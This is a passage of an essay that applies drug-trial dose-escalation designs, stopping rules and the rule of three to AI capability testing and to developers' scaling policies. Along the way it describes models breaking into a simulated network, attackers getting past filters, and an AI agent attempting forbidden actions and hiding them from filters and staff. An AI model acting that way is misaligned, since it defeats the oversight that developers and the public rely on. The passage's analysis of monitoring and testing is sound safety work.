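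With the usual settings and a target toxicity rate of 25%, the cut-offs are 19.7% and 29.8%. Investigators raise the dose if none of three patients has a dose-limiting toxicity, keep it the same if one of four does, and lower it if one of three does. With a target of 30%, the cut-offs are 23.6% and 35.9%, so investigators rightly keep the dose the same when one of three patients has a toxicity.

BOIN can come close to reproducing the 3+3 rule. *Should the choice of BOIN design parameter p.tox only depend on the* (2024) reports settings that give the same decisions as a variant of 3+3 in which six people must take a dose before the investigators select it. Like 3+3, BOIN uses only the results at the current dose to choose the next one, but it combines the results from all doses to select the final one. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* (Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues,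 2022) describes versions for drug combinations and delayed toxicity.

Delayed toxicity is a problem for all these designs, because waiting for every patient to finish a long observation window can stretch a trial over years. In 2000 Cheung and Chappell adapted the CRM to use data from patients who are still under observation. A patient who has had no toxicity so far contributes 1 − wp to the likelihood instead of 1 − p, where w is the share of the window completed (0.5 for a patient halfway through).

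In the example, suppose nobody at dose 2 has had a toxicity, but only one person has finished the 28-day window. The other two are on day 14 and day 7, so their values of w are 0.5 and 0.25. The estimate for dose 3 is then 23.1%, compared with 26.6% before the trial and 20.8% if all three had finished.

This method assumes that harm is equally likely at any time during the window. If toxicities come mostly at the end, a patient at the halfway point provides almost no evidence but still counts as half a patient. Investigators can choose weights that rise more slowly if they know when the harm tends to appear, but nobody knew this for fialuridine.

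### How the designs compare

*Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies*, a paper on a kidney disease, compared the 3+3 design with the CRM in 10,000 simulated trials per scenario. It defined the right dose as one with a true toxicity rate of 30%.

| True rates at four doses | 3+3 selects a right dose | CRM selects a right dose | 3+3 selects a dose above 30% | CRM selects a dose above 30% |
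|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 30, 40, 60% | 34.6% | 62.2% | 15.2% | 26.9% |
| 5, 5, 30, 30% | 46.4% | 72.4% | | |
| 5, 10, 15, 30% | 30.5% | 42.4% | | |
| 0, 25, 30, 45% | 25.0% | 33.9% | 4.6% | 12.4% |

The continual reassessment method (CRM) found a right dose more often than the 3+3 design in every scenario. In half of the first scenario's trials, the 3+3 design chose a dose with no toxicity. This follows from the formula, since a dose with a 30% toxicity rate has only a 49% chance of passing.

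The CRM was also more likely to select a dose that was too toxic, doing so in 27% of trials in the first scenario, against 15% for 3+3. The comparison is a little unfair to 3+3, which in effect aims for a 20% toxicity rate, but a team that worries more about overdosing than underdosing could reasonably count this against the CRM. Neither design was reliable. The simulated CRM trials needed only about 12 people, and in two of the four scenarios they missed the right dose more than half the time.

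Most other simulations also show that the 3+3 design selects the right dose less often than newer designs, which differ much less from each other. *A Unified Decision Framework for Phase I Dose-Finding Designs* (2021) showed that BOIN and several competing designs use essentially the same decision method and perform very similarly. The *Systematic comparison* adds that every design is accurate only when neighbouring doses differ clearly in toxicity.

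Results from actual trials are harder to interpret. *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology* (James, Symeonides and colleagues, 2016) re-analysed data on a cancer drug and found that the 3+3 design and six versions of the CRM all identified the correct dose. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* reviewed 84 trials of targeted cancer drugs. An average of nine patients per trial took more than the maximum tolerated dose under the 3+3 design, compared with four under a modified CRM. But only six trials used the CRM, and their teams may have been more careful in other ways.

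These findings have changed practice slowly. In that review, 49% of trials used 3+3 and 7% used the modified CRM. *Assessing the reporting quality of early phase dose-finding trial protocols* later examined 58 cancer trial protocols. Of these, 42 (72%) used a counting rule such as 3+3, seven used a design in BOIN's class, which combines a model with a ready-made table, and four used a full model such as the CRM. *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials*, from 2025, still calls algorithm-based designs like 3+3 the mainstream method.

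The case for 3+3 is mainly practical. A doctor can apply it without a computer and explain it to a patient or an ethics committee in a minute. It often needs fewer participants than a model-based design, according to *Robustness Assessment of Oncology Dose-Finding Trials Using the Modified Fragility Index*. Some doctors also worry that they couldn't overrule a statistical model, though investigators can always choose a lower dose than the CRM recommends.

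This was a strong case in 1990, when few hospitals could run the CRM. It is much weaker now that BOIN offers a table that is nearly as simple and lets investigators choose the target. According to *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies*, the FDA also considers model-based designs more likely to recommend the correct dose.

### What these rules would need from AI

An AI developer could use the same kind of rule to decide on its next capability step, treating each new model as a dose. It would run a set number of trials, count the harmful events and then go up, stay or stop. The results would be useful only if the steps were small, the risk rose smoothly, and the harms were mild enough to learn from.

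Small steps matter because investigators learn how toxic a dose is only by giving it. If the toxicity rate rises from 10% to 20%, a cohort of three will have 0.6 toxicities on average before anyone decides what to do next. If the rate jumps from 10% to 90%, the average is 2.7, but the trial stops after those three people. A developer that releases a new model to everyone at once can't limit the harm this way.

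AI developers have tended to allow larger steps than drug investigators do. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic had to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, while the largest step in the modified Fibonacci sequence is a doubling. The fourfold limit also did not shrink as models became more dangerous. Two such steps multiply effective compute by 16, a larger increase than five Fibonacci steps produce.

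The CRM depends most on smoothness, because it uses results at one dose to estimate toxicity at the next. In the worked example, suppose ten people take dose 2 and none has a toxicity. The estimated toxicity rate at dose 3 falls from 26.6% to 14.0%, and dose 4, at 25.8%, becomes the closest to the target. If toxicity actually leaps to 90% at dose 3, each good result at dose 2 has made a disastrous step look safer. Many protocols forbid skipping an untested dose, which would limit the damage here but not prevent it.

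The investigators could build a leap into the prior curve only if they knew where the leap was. The *web tool* paper therefore warns against a curve of 1%, 20%, 85%, 90% and 95%. With a target of 20%, that curve would keep the trial at dose 2, and it would probably work badly if any other dose were the right one.

### A sudden jump in hacking ability

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a result that looks like such a leap. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate weak point. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed.

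Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for its successor. The institute had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive said he had expected the network to hold for much longer. The models were tested with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure their ability, not what the public could do with them.

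Suppose a developer had used the 3+3 rule with a successful break-in as the toxic event. GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed, with no break-ins in three runs, and GPT-6 Astra would have failed, with three in three. The rule would have caught the problem in just three runs, for about $1,300 at the median cost of $429 each, but it would have given no warning beforehand. A CRM would have done worse, because Sol's repeated failures to break in would have lowered the estimated chance that the next model would succeed.

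The jump looks smaller on other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two models on hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, using real software and hardware. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a task at the top level. A developer watching these scores would have seen a large but gradual improvement.

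One probable reason for the difference is that breaking into a whole network requires a long series of steps, so a modest improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the attack. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, all of which must work. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete the attack in about 1% of attempts, while one that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete it in about 82%.

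A developer should therefore measure partial progress as well as the final outcome, for instance by recording how far into the network each model gets. This would make the curve smoother and give some warning. But the final outcome is what affects society, and a smooth curve on the single steps is reassuring only if someone has worked out what it means for the whole attack. Tasks are also hard to rank by difficulty, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Irregular's hard tasks than on its easy ones.

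Success rates on the Zero Energy test no longer distinguish the newest models. Both Astra models succeed 100% of the time, but the later one took a median of 15.4 hours instead of 42.6 and cost $168 instead of $429. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore attempt two and a half times as many attacks with the later model.

### Measuring steps by pretraining loss

Some AI researchers have proposed pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, as a more continuous measure of dose. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures for the first time and argued that developers should use the measure in shared safety standards.

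His proposal resembles dose escalation. Developers would agree on a series of "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor models had reached a specified milestone, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains. Developers would go up because their safeguards had improved, whereas investigators in a drug trial go up because the last dose did little harm. This change is sensible when nobody wants to measure the harm by letting it happen, but it requires a milestone that an outsider can check.

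Developers cannot rely on the calendar alone to decide when to test, because the pace of progress can change. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after a turning point in February 2026. With a new model every 49 days, the average step between models would have been 0.003 on the old trend and 0.021 on the new one. The same rule requiring a test every few months would have allowed steps seven times as large after the turning point.

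Pachocki expects important new abilities, though he does not know which ones, to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. One recent OpenAI model has a loss of about 0.76. Reaching 0.70 from there would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

It is unclear how long the faster rate will last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once. If so, the fall is a single large step rather than a lasting change in the rate. That would be good news for anyone trying to predict 2027, but not for anyone deciding how far apart to place the tests, because dose-escalation designs handle large single steps badly.

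A model's loss is also only loosely related to what it can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from later reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved a great deal. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

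The reverse can happen too, because whether the curve is smooth depends on which measure the developer plots. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two indices of capability do not show the sharp break that appears in OpenAI's loss figures. To explain the gap, METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use long outputs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found that when reasoning models arrived, progress sped up on some measures but not on a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

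Limiting loss alone would be like limiting the dose of only one drug in a combination. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but stressed that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Companies that reached the limit would have an incentive to do more reinforcement learning, as Lorica notes, and it has alignment problems of its own. A developer could reduce this problem by setting separate limits on loss and on tested abilities, and stopping at whichever it reached first.

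Comparing loss between companies is harder still because each measures it on its own data, so 0.76 at OpenAI does not correspond to 0.76 at Google. Nobody knows how low loss can go, either. Near the minimum, a very small fall might bring a large increase in ability, so equal steps in loss would become more dangerous as loss approached it. Drug investigators address a similar worry by taking smaller steps as the dose rises.

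### The rate of harm to accept

A target toxicity rate of 25% can suit a cancer drug because the toxicity is usually treatable. Many older drugs also work better at higher doses, though researchers increasingly doubt this is true of newer ones. The same target would be absurd for an AI system that might help cause an epidemic.

The 3+3 rule would almost never detect such a risk. If each use of a system had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the system would pass 99.9% of the time. The rule would even let the developer go up a level after one catastrophe in six uses.

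The CRM is also poorly suited to catastrophic harms because it moves towards its target rate of harm from both directions. If the estimated rate is well below a target of 25%, the method recommends a higher dose, but nobody should aim for a particular rate of catastrophe. Lowering the target does not help much. At a target of one in 1,000, a developer would need about 1,000 uses to expect a single event, and that event would be the catastrophe the developer was trying to avoid.

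If the developer counts milder events instead, it can work backwards to an acceptable rate for them. Suppose an AI agent sometimes attempts a forbidden action, and a filter fails to stop one attempt in 1,000. If customers will give the agents a million tasks and the developer wants to expect no more than one successful attempt, then:

highest acceptable rate of attempts = 1 ÷ (1,000,000 × 0.001) = 0.1%

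At a rate of 25%, 250 attempts would succeed. The calculation assumes the filter works equally well against every attempt, which is optimistic because a more capable model may be better at getting past it.

The number of tasks belongs in this formula, which is a departure from drug testing. Investigators can set the same 25% limit whether 500 or 50,000 patients will eventually take a cancer drug, because each patient weighs a personal risk against a personal benefit. A catastrophe affects everyone, so the rate a developer can accept has to fall as use grows. If the agents in the example took on 100 million tasks instead of one million, the highest acceptable rate of attempts would drop from 0.1% to 0.001%, even with the same model and filter.

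## Stopping rules, and what a small trial can rule out

Investigators use dose-escalation designs to choose the next dose and stopping rules to decide whether to continue. A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, for halting a trial or an escalation based on the data. Without one, people who check results repeatedly and can stop whenever they like will reach false conclusions more often than they expect.

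### Repeated looks at the data

Investigators who compare a drug with a placebo in a trial usually calculate a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug had no effect. By convention, they call a result significant if the p-value is below 5%, so a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing a single test.

If researchers test the data after each fifth of the patients and stop at the first significant result, a useless drug's chance of passing rises to 14.2%. The chance would be 22.6% if each test used only new patients, but it is lower because later tests reuse the earlier data.

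Statisticians correct for repeated looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at each one. In 1977 Pocock proposed using the same strict threshold at every look. Two years later, O'Brien and Fleming proposed thresholds that are very strict early and close to the usual 5% at the end. Both methods keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%.

| Look | False positives so far if every look uses 5% | Pocock threshold | O'Brien-Fleming threshold |
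|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Pocock's thresholds make it easier to stop early but set a stricter threshold for the final analysis. A final p-value of 3% would pass under O'Brien-Fleming but not under Pocock. Many investigators prefer O'Brien-Fleming because results from the first fifth of the patients are erratic and they would rather not act on them.

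In their original form, both methods require investigators to fix the number and spacing of looks in advance. Lan and DeMets removed this restriction in 1983 with alpha spending. Alpha is the total chance of a false positive, here 5%, and investigators decide beforehand how fast they may use it up. The simplest plan uses it in proportion to the data, so by 30% of the data they can use up to 1.5 percentage points. If they then add an unplanned look at 50%, they can use one more point, but the total across all looks still can't exceed 5%.

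An AI developer faces the same problem when it retests a model until it passes. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the developer makes ten trivial changes to the model and runs an independent version of the test after each one, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%. A developer that publishes only the last result hides the other nine tests.

### Stopping for harm

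Investigators need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. If they stop early for benefit, doctors may give the drug to many thousands of people based on a small trial that probably overestimated the effect and collected too little safety data. If they wrongly stop early for harm, they usually lose some time and money.

In an invented example, 5% of patients with a certain disease develop liver damage even without a new drug. The investigators fear that the drug raises this to 30%, and they check the first ten patients who take it. If they halt at three cases, they will stop a harmless drug 1% of the time but let the harmful one continue 38% of the time. If they halt at two cases, the false alarms rise to 9% and the misses fall to 15%. Most people would choose the second rule, though it would be a poor standard for declaring that a drug works.

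After a halt, investigators stop giving the drug but keep watching the people who took it, because harm can appear after the last dose, as it did in some of the fialuridine patients. They look for the cause, often with an independent monitoring board that can see who received the drug and who received the placebo. They may then end the trial, or propose to resume it at a lower dose, with extra tests or without the patients most at risk. If a regulator ordered the halt, it must also agree before the trial resumes. Restarting a trial can take months, and it should take longer than stopping one, which can take minutes.

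### The rule of three

A stopping rule can respond only to harm that occurs during the trial. Investigators therefore also need to know what they have learned if nothing happens. If each person has a probability p of some harm, the chance that n people all escape it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

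The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The result is a 95% upper limit, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, a trial of that size would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no cases.

| People treated, none harmed | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
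| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A 3+3 trial can therefore move to a higher dose even when its results are compatible with the current dose harming 63% of people. The rule works tolerably well because investigators start low and raise the dose slowly, so they have other reasons to think the dose is safe.

To rule out a harm that affects one person in 1,000, investigators need to test about 3,000 people and see no cases. If one case occurs, they need about 4,750 people. When the harm also occurs without the drug, as liver damage does, they need a control group and usually many more people.

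### Applying the rule to AI misuse

*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by the physician Schons, proposes that AI developers use this rule to test whether people can misuse a model. When he wrote it, a developer typically asked three to ten experts to try to draw out a dangerous ability. If the experts work as one team and fail, n is 1, and the upper limit on the success rate of similar teams is 95%.

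Schons uses a scale of attackers developed by the research organisation RAND and assumes how many attackers exist worldwide at each level. He then asks for three times as many test attempts as there are attackers. The total cost in the table is the number of attempts multiplied by the budget for each attempt.

| Attacker | Budget | Assumed number worldwide | Attempts needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
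| Level 1 (amateur) | $1,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | $300 million |
| Level 3 | $1 million | 1,000 | 3,000 | $3 billion |
| Level 4 | $10 million | 100 | 300 | $3 billion |

Schons compares the $3 billion for level 3 with about $30 million for a Phase III trial. A general-purpose model might need several such tests, one for each kind of misuse, so he suggests narrowing what a model can do, for instance by training it only on code. He leaves out states with $1 billion to spend because they could build a frontier model themselves.

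He cites Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a chatbot, as evidence that testing on this scale is possible. Players have spent a total of 25 years on it over more than a million sessions. But that is only about 13 minutes a session, and an attacker who had a grudge and $1,000 to spend would try for longer.

The proposal is also less cautious than its cost suggests. If 1,000 attackers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of success, one success is expected, and the chance of at least one is 63%. To bring the expected number down to 0.01, a developer would need to run 300,000 test attempts without a success, which at $1 million each would cost $300 billion. No company will pay for that, so statistical testing alone can't rule out a catastrophe at this level.

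### What counts as a separate test

The rule of three assumes independent subjects. Patients in a trial have different bodies and histories, whereas every run of an AI model uses the same model and often nearly the same instructions. A developer that ran its model 3,000 times on a computer, to save the money of recruiting 3,000 teams, would therefore not meet that assumption.

Suppose the developer runs 30 scenarios 100 times each and sees no harm. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, the correction for linked users divides the 3,000 runs by 50.5, leaving the equivalent of about 59 independent runs. The upper limit is then about 5% instead of 0.1%. If the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, only the 30 scenarios count, and the limit is 9.5%.

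Repeated runs are still the right way to find out how often a model misbehaves in one particular situation, but they provide little information about situations the developer never tried. The developer must also start the count again for each new model, unless they can show that it behaves like the last one.

Attackers make the problem worse because they search for failures. If one prompt in 100,000 gets past a filter, a developer who tests 3,000 random prompts will probably find none. An attacker who automates the search and tries a million will almost certainly find one, and can then reuse or share it. Schons partly allows for this, because each of his trials is a whole team's search rather than a single prompt.

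A developer can also test by searching for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding ways past the filters that block help with biological weapons. The company aimed for the system to match or beat the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. It compared the system with bounties it ran between April and September 2026 and judged that it had met the goal. Searching is a better test against attackers than random sampling, but it gives no upper limit. The result shows that the developer searches at least as well as the bounty hunters did, but a state's attackers may search better than both.

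Nobody can calculate a rate for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Before the event, the record would show no cases in n days, and the rule of three would give an upper limit on the daily risk that is far too high to be reassuring.

The best reply is that developers can count precursors, since a catastrophe usually needs several things to go wrong. For example, an AI agent might cause a disaster only if it attempts a forbidden action, a filter misses the attempt and the staff fail to intervene. If the developer sees no attempts in 3,000 ordinary tasks, no misses in 3,000 staged attempts and no failures in 300 staff drills, the upper limits are one in 1,000, one in 1,000 and one in 100. Their product is one in 100 million, which takes 6,300 tests to reach instead of the 300 million needed to test for the disaster directly.

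The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and with a capable model they may not be. An agent that hides an action from the filter may hide it from the staff too. If everything that gets past the filter also fools the staff, the limit is one in a million, a hundred times higher. The precursors are still worth counting, because even one attempt in those 3,000 tasks would give the developer a chance to act before anyone was hurt.

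### Capability thresholds as stopping rules

AI developers have mostly written rules that are triggered by what a model can do, rather than by harm it has already caused. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the approach, called these rules "if-then commitments" in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer will delay release or further development until certain protections are in place.

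Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise someone making a chemical or biological weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model would cross the threshold, or "tripwire", if its advice gave that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

This is a more practical target than one in 1,000. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, excluding a 10% success rate would require 29 people to attempt the task and all fail, at a cost of about $1.45 million. Nobody could ethically run the experiment with a real weapon, so Karnofsky suggests laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute. He notes that most developers instead relied on tests much easier than the real task, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but once models pass, the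 developer learns very little from the test at the stage when it most needs the information.

The table compares four rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical". The Google DeepMind text is the 2024 version that Karnofsky quotes. The last row is an operating rule OpenAI introduced in August 2026 for training and testing its most capable models.

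| Rule | Trigger | What stops | What permits resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Model could replace the company's researchers, or AI progress doubles in pace | Development and release, but only under certain competitive conditions | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the loss of Anthropic's lead |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Model reaches High or Critical | Release at High; at Critical, development also needs safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
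| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Model reaches an early warning level in tests | Release or development, unless Google adds other precautions | Protections chosen case by case |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary | The activity in question | No general condition |

Anthropic's trigger, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, looks the most exact. It requires AI to advance as much in one year as it would in two at the earlier rate, with automated research plausibly a large part of the cause. To apply it, the company has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

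OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities in words. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, finds the High threshold for cybersecurity vague. The threshold depends on a model automating attacks, although a model could greatly strengthen human hackers before it could do that. The critique also finds it unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse must provide. A drug protocol would be similarly vague if it called for stopping when side effects were "insufficiently minimized."

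The August rule is much closer to a stopping rule for harm. OpenAI's staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports two further measures from November. Training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and research systems can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Machines can log these triggers for auditors to check.

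OpenAI has been less specific about restarting. After the Hugging Face hack, it reviewed its suspended research item by item and resumed some of it only after changes. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. For now, the company describes full safety cases as an aspiration. If it adopts this requirement as a binding rule, it will have something like the written case a drug company makes to a regulator after a hold.

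### When competitors affect the rule

Under its first policy, GovAI explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Under the current policy, Anthropic commits to delay a model that crosses the automated research threshold if it has either clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that catastrophic risk is contained.

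In the first situation, the delay can end because a rival has caught up, even if the model is no safer. No drug company may restart a halted trial because a competitor has begun dosing. Anthropic does not want to be the only company that pauses, but it commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

OpenAI made a similar exception in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). Karnofsky had recommended such "escape clauses" for early voluntary commitments. He thought that, in the long run, voluntary rules would not stop companies from racing for large commercial rewards, and that governments would have to impose stricter rules.

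These clauses make it hard to say in advance when anyone will stop. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If a model crosses the automated research threshold, the policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers it, but crossing the threshold does not by itself halt anything.

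Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The policy allows for such a pause, and Anthropic had clarified in April that it might pause outside the two listed situations. The company's willingness to stop counts in its favour, but an outsider could not have worked out from the policy when it would stop.

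### Changing the rule after seeing the data

Developers have often revised their thresholds as models approached them. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that a model that met its original threshold for copying itself and acting autonomously would prompt further evaluation instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. The company said it had set that threshold while still working out what the threats were, and now thought these abilities did not justify the stronger safeguards.

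In the same revision, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance. It argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are reasonable objections to a bad test, but the decision removed the main protection against a developer choosing the test after seeing the result.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards, known as ASL-3, to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that this was more likely to happen through a way around its filters than through theft by one of a few employees. That may well be right, but the argument would have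 been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic made its commitment to pause depend on competitors. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, objected that the earlier policy had read as unconditional and that Anthropic's employees had never described it otherwise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz agreed that the company was largely giving up hard commitments, but thought abandoning them openly was more honest than quietly breaking them later.

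In July 2026, Anthropic made its research threshold harder to cross by specifying that it would not be met if AI's contribution merely offset a slowdown from other causes. That change made things easier for the developer, but not every revision has. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August after finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said it wanted the framework to cover training, the stage at which the Hugging Face hack happened, as well as release.

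Drug investigators also amend their protocols as they learn more. But they need approval for important changes, and statisticians distrust any stopping boundary changed after someone has seen the results. One possible compromise is to follow alpha spending, which lets investigators change when they analyze the data but not how much error they accept. A developer could similarly improve its tests as often as it liked but apply any looser threshold only to models it had not yet begun to test.

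## Larger trials, approval and withdrawal

A dose-escalation trial can't show whether a drug helps anyone, and it can easily miss harm that is uncommon, slow to appear or similar to the disease's own effects. Companies run Phase II and Phase III trials to test for benefit and look for these harms, and regulators keep collecting evidence after approval.

### What a comparison group adds

Investigators in a Phase I trial count harms among people who took the drug. That count is enough to identify the drug as the cause when the harm hardly ever happens otherwise, as when six healthy men all needed intensive care on the same day. It isn't enough when the disease can cause the same harm. If 8% of heart patients die within a year of starting a new drug, the drug may have caused some deaths, prevented others or had no effect.

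Phase III investigators therefore use a control group, and usually assign patients to it at random. If doctors chose who got the new drug, they might give it to their sickest patients, which would make the drug look worse than it is. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody has measured. Where possible, investigators also keep patients and staff from knowing which treatment each patient is getting.

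Comparisons need many people. If a harm affects a share p of patients without the drug and a share q with it, investigators need roughly this number in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)^2

To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% threshold, a trial needs about 200 people per group if the drug doubles the rate of a harm from 10% to 20%. It needs about 2,300 per group if the rate doubles from 1% to 2%, and about 23,500 if it doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. Few Phase III trials are that large, so an approved drug may still have serious uncommon harms.

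Phase III investigators also try to measure the outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. This can take years, so they sometimes measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as tumour shrinkage or blood pressure. A surrogate is useful only if a drug that improves it also improves the outcome that matters to patients.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* describes the plausible explanation doctors had: an extra beat can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats should therefore have saved lives.

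A pilot study that began in 1982 compared four such drugs with a placebo in 500 patients. It was too small to show whether any of them affected mortality, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

The full trial, CAST, tested three drugs. Investigators first gave them to 2,309 heart attack survivors and used a portable heart monitor to check for extra beats. The drugs suppressed these beats in 75% of the patients. Only those patients entered the main comparison, in which investigators randomly assigned them to stay on an active drug or take a placebo (*Preliminary report*, 1989).

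The investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. In the final count, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients taking either drug had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
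| Total | 63 | 26 |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients. They had improved the surrogate in every patient before the comparison began, so the trial tested the doctors' reasoning under the most favourable conditions. Without the placebo group, the harm would have been very hard to see, because a doctor with 100 such patients would have had about eight deaths instead of three or four, among people with damaged hearts whose recordings had improved.

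Milder events gave no warning either. Fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and other non-lethal problems were about equally common in both groups.

The investigators continued with the third drug, moricizine, and enrolled patients at higher risk of serious rhythm problems. They also stopped that trial early, because too many patients died in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit looked unlikely, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992).

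Some surrogates are reliable. Large trials measured both blood pressure and strokes, and showed that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. But a plausible mechanism and a correlation with death were not enough to justify measuring extra heartbeats instead of survival.

### Rofecoxib: a common harm found late

Rofecoxib was a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. It treated arthritis and damaged the stomach less than older drugs did. The FDA approved it in May 1999.

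The first clear warning came from the VIGOR trial, which compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib roughly halved serious damage to the digestive system. But 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*.

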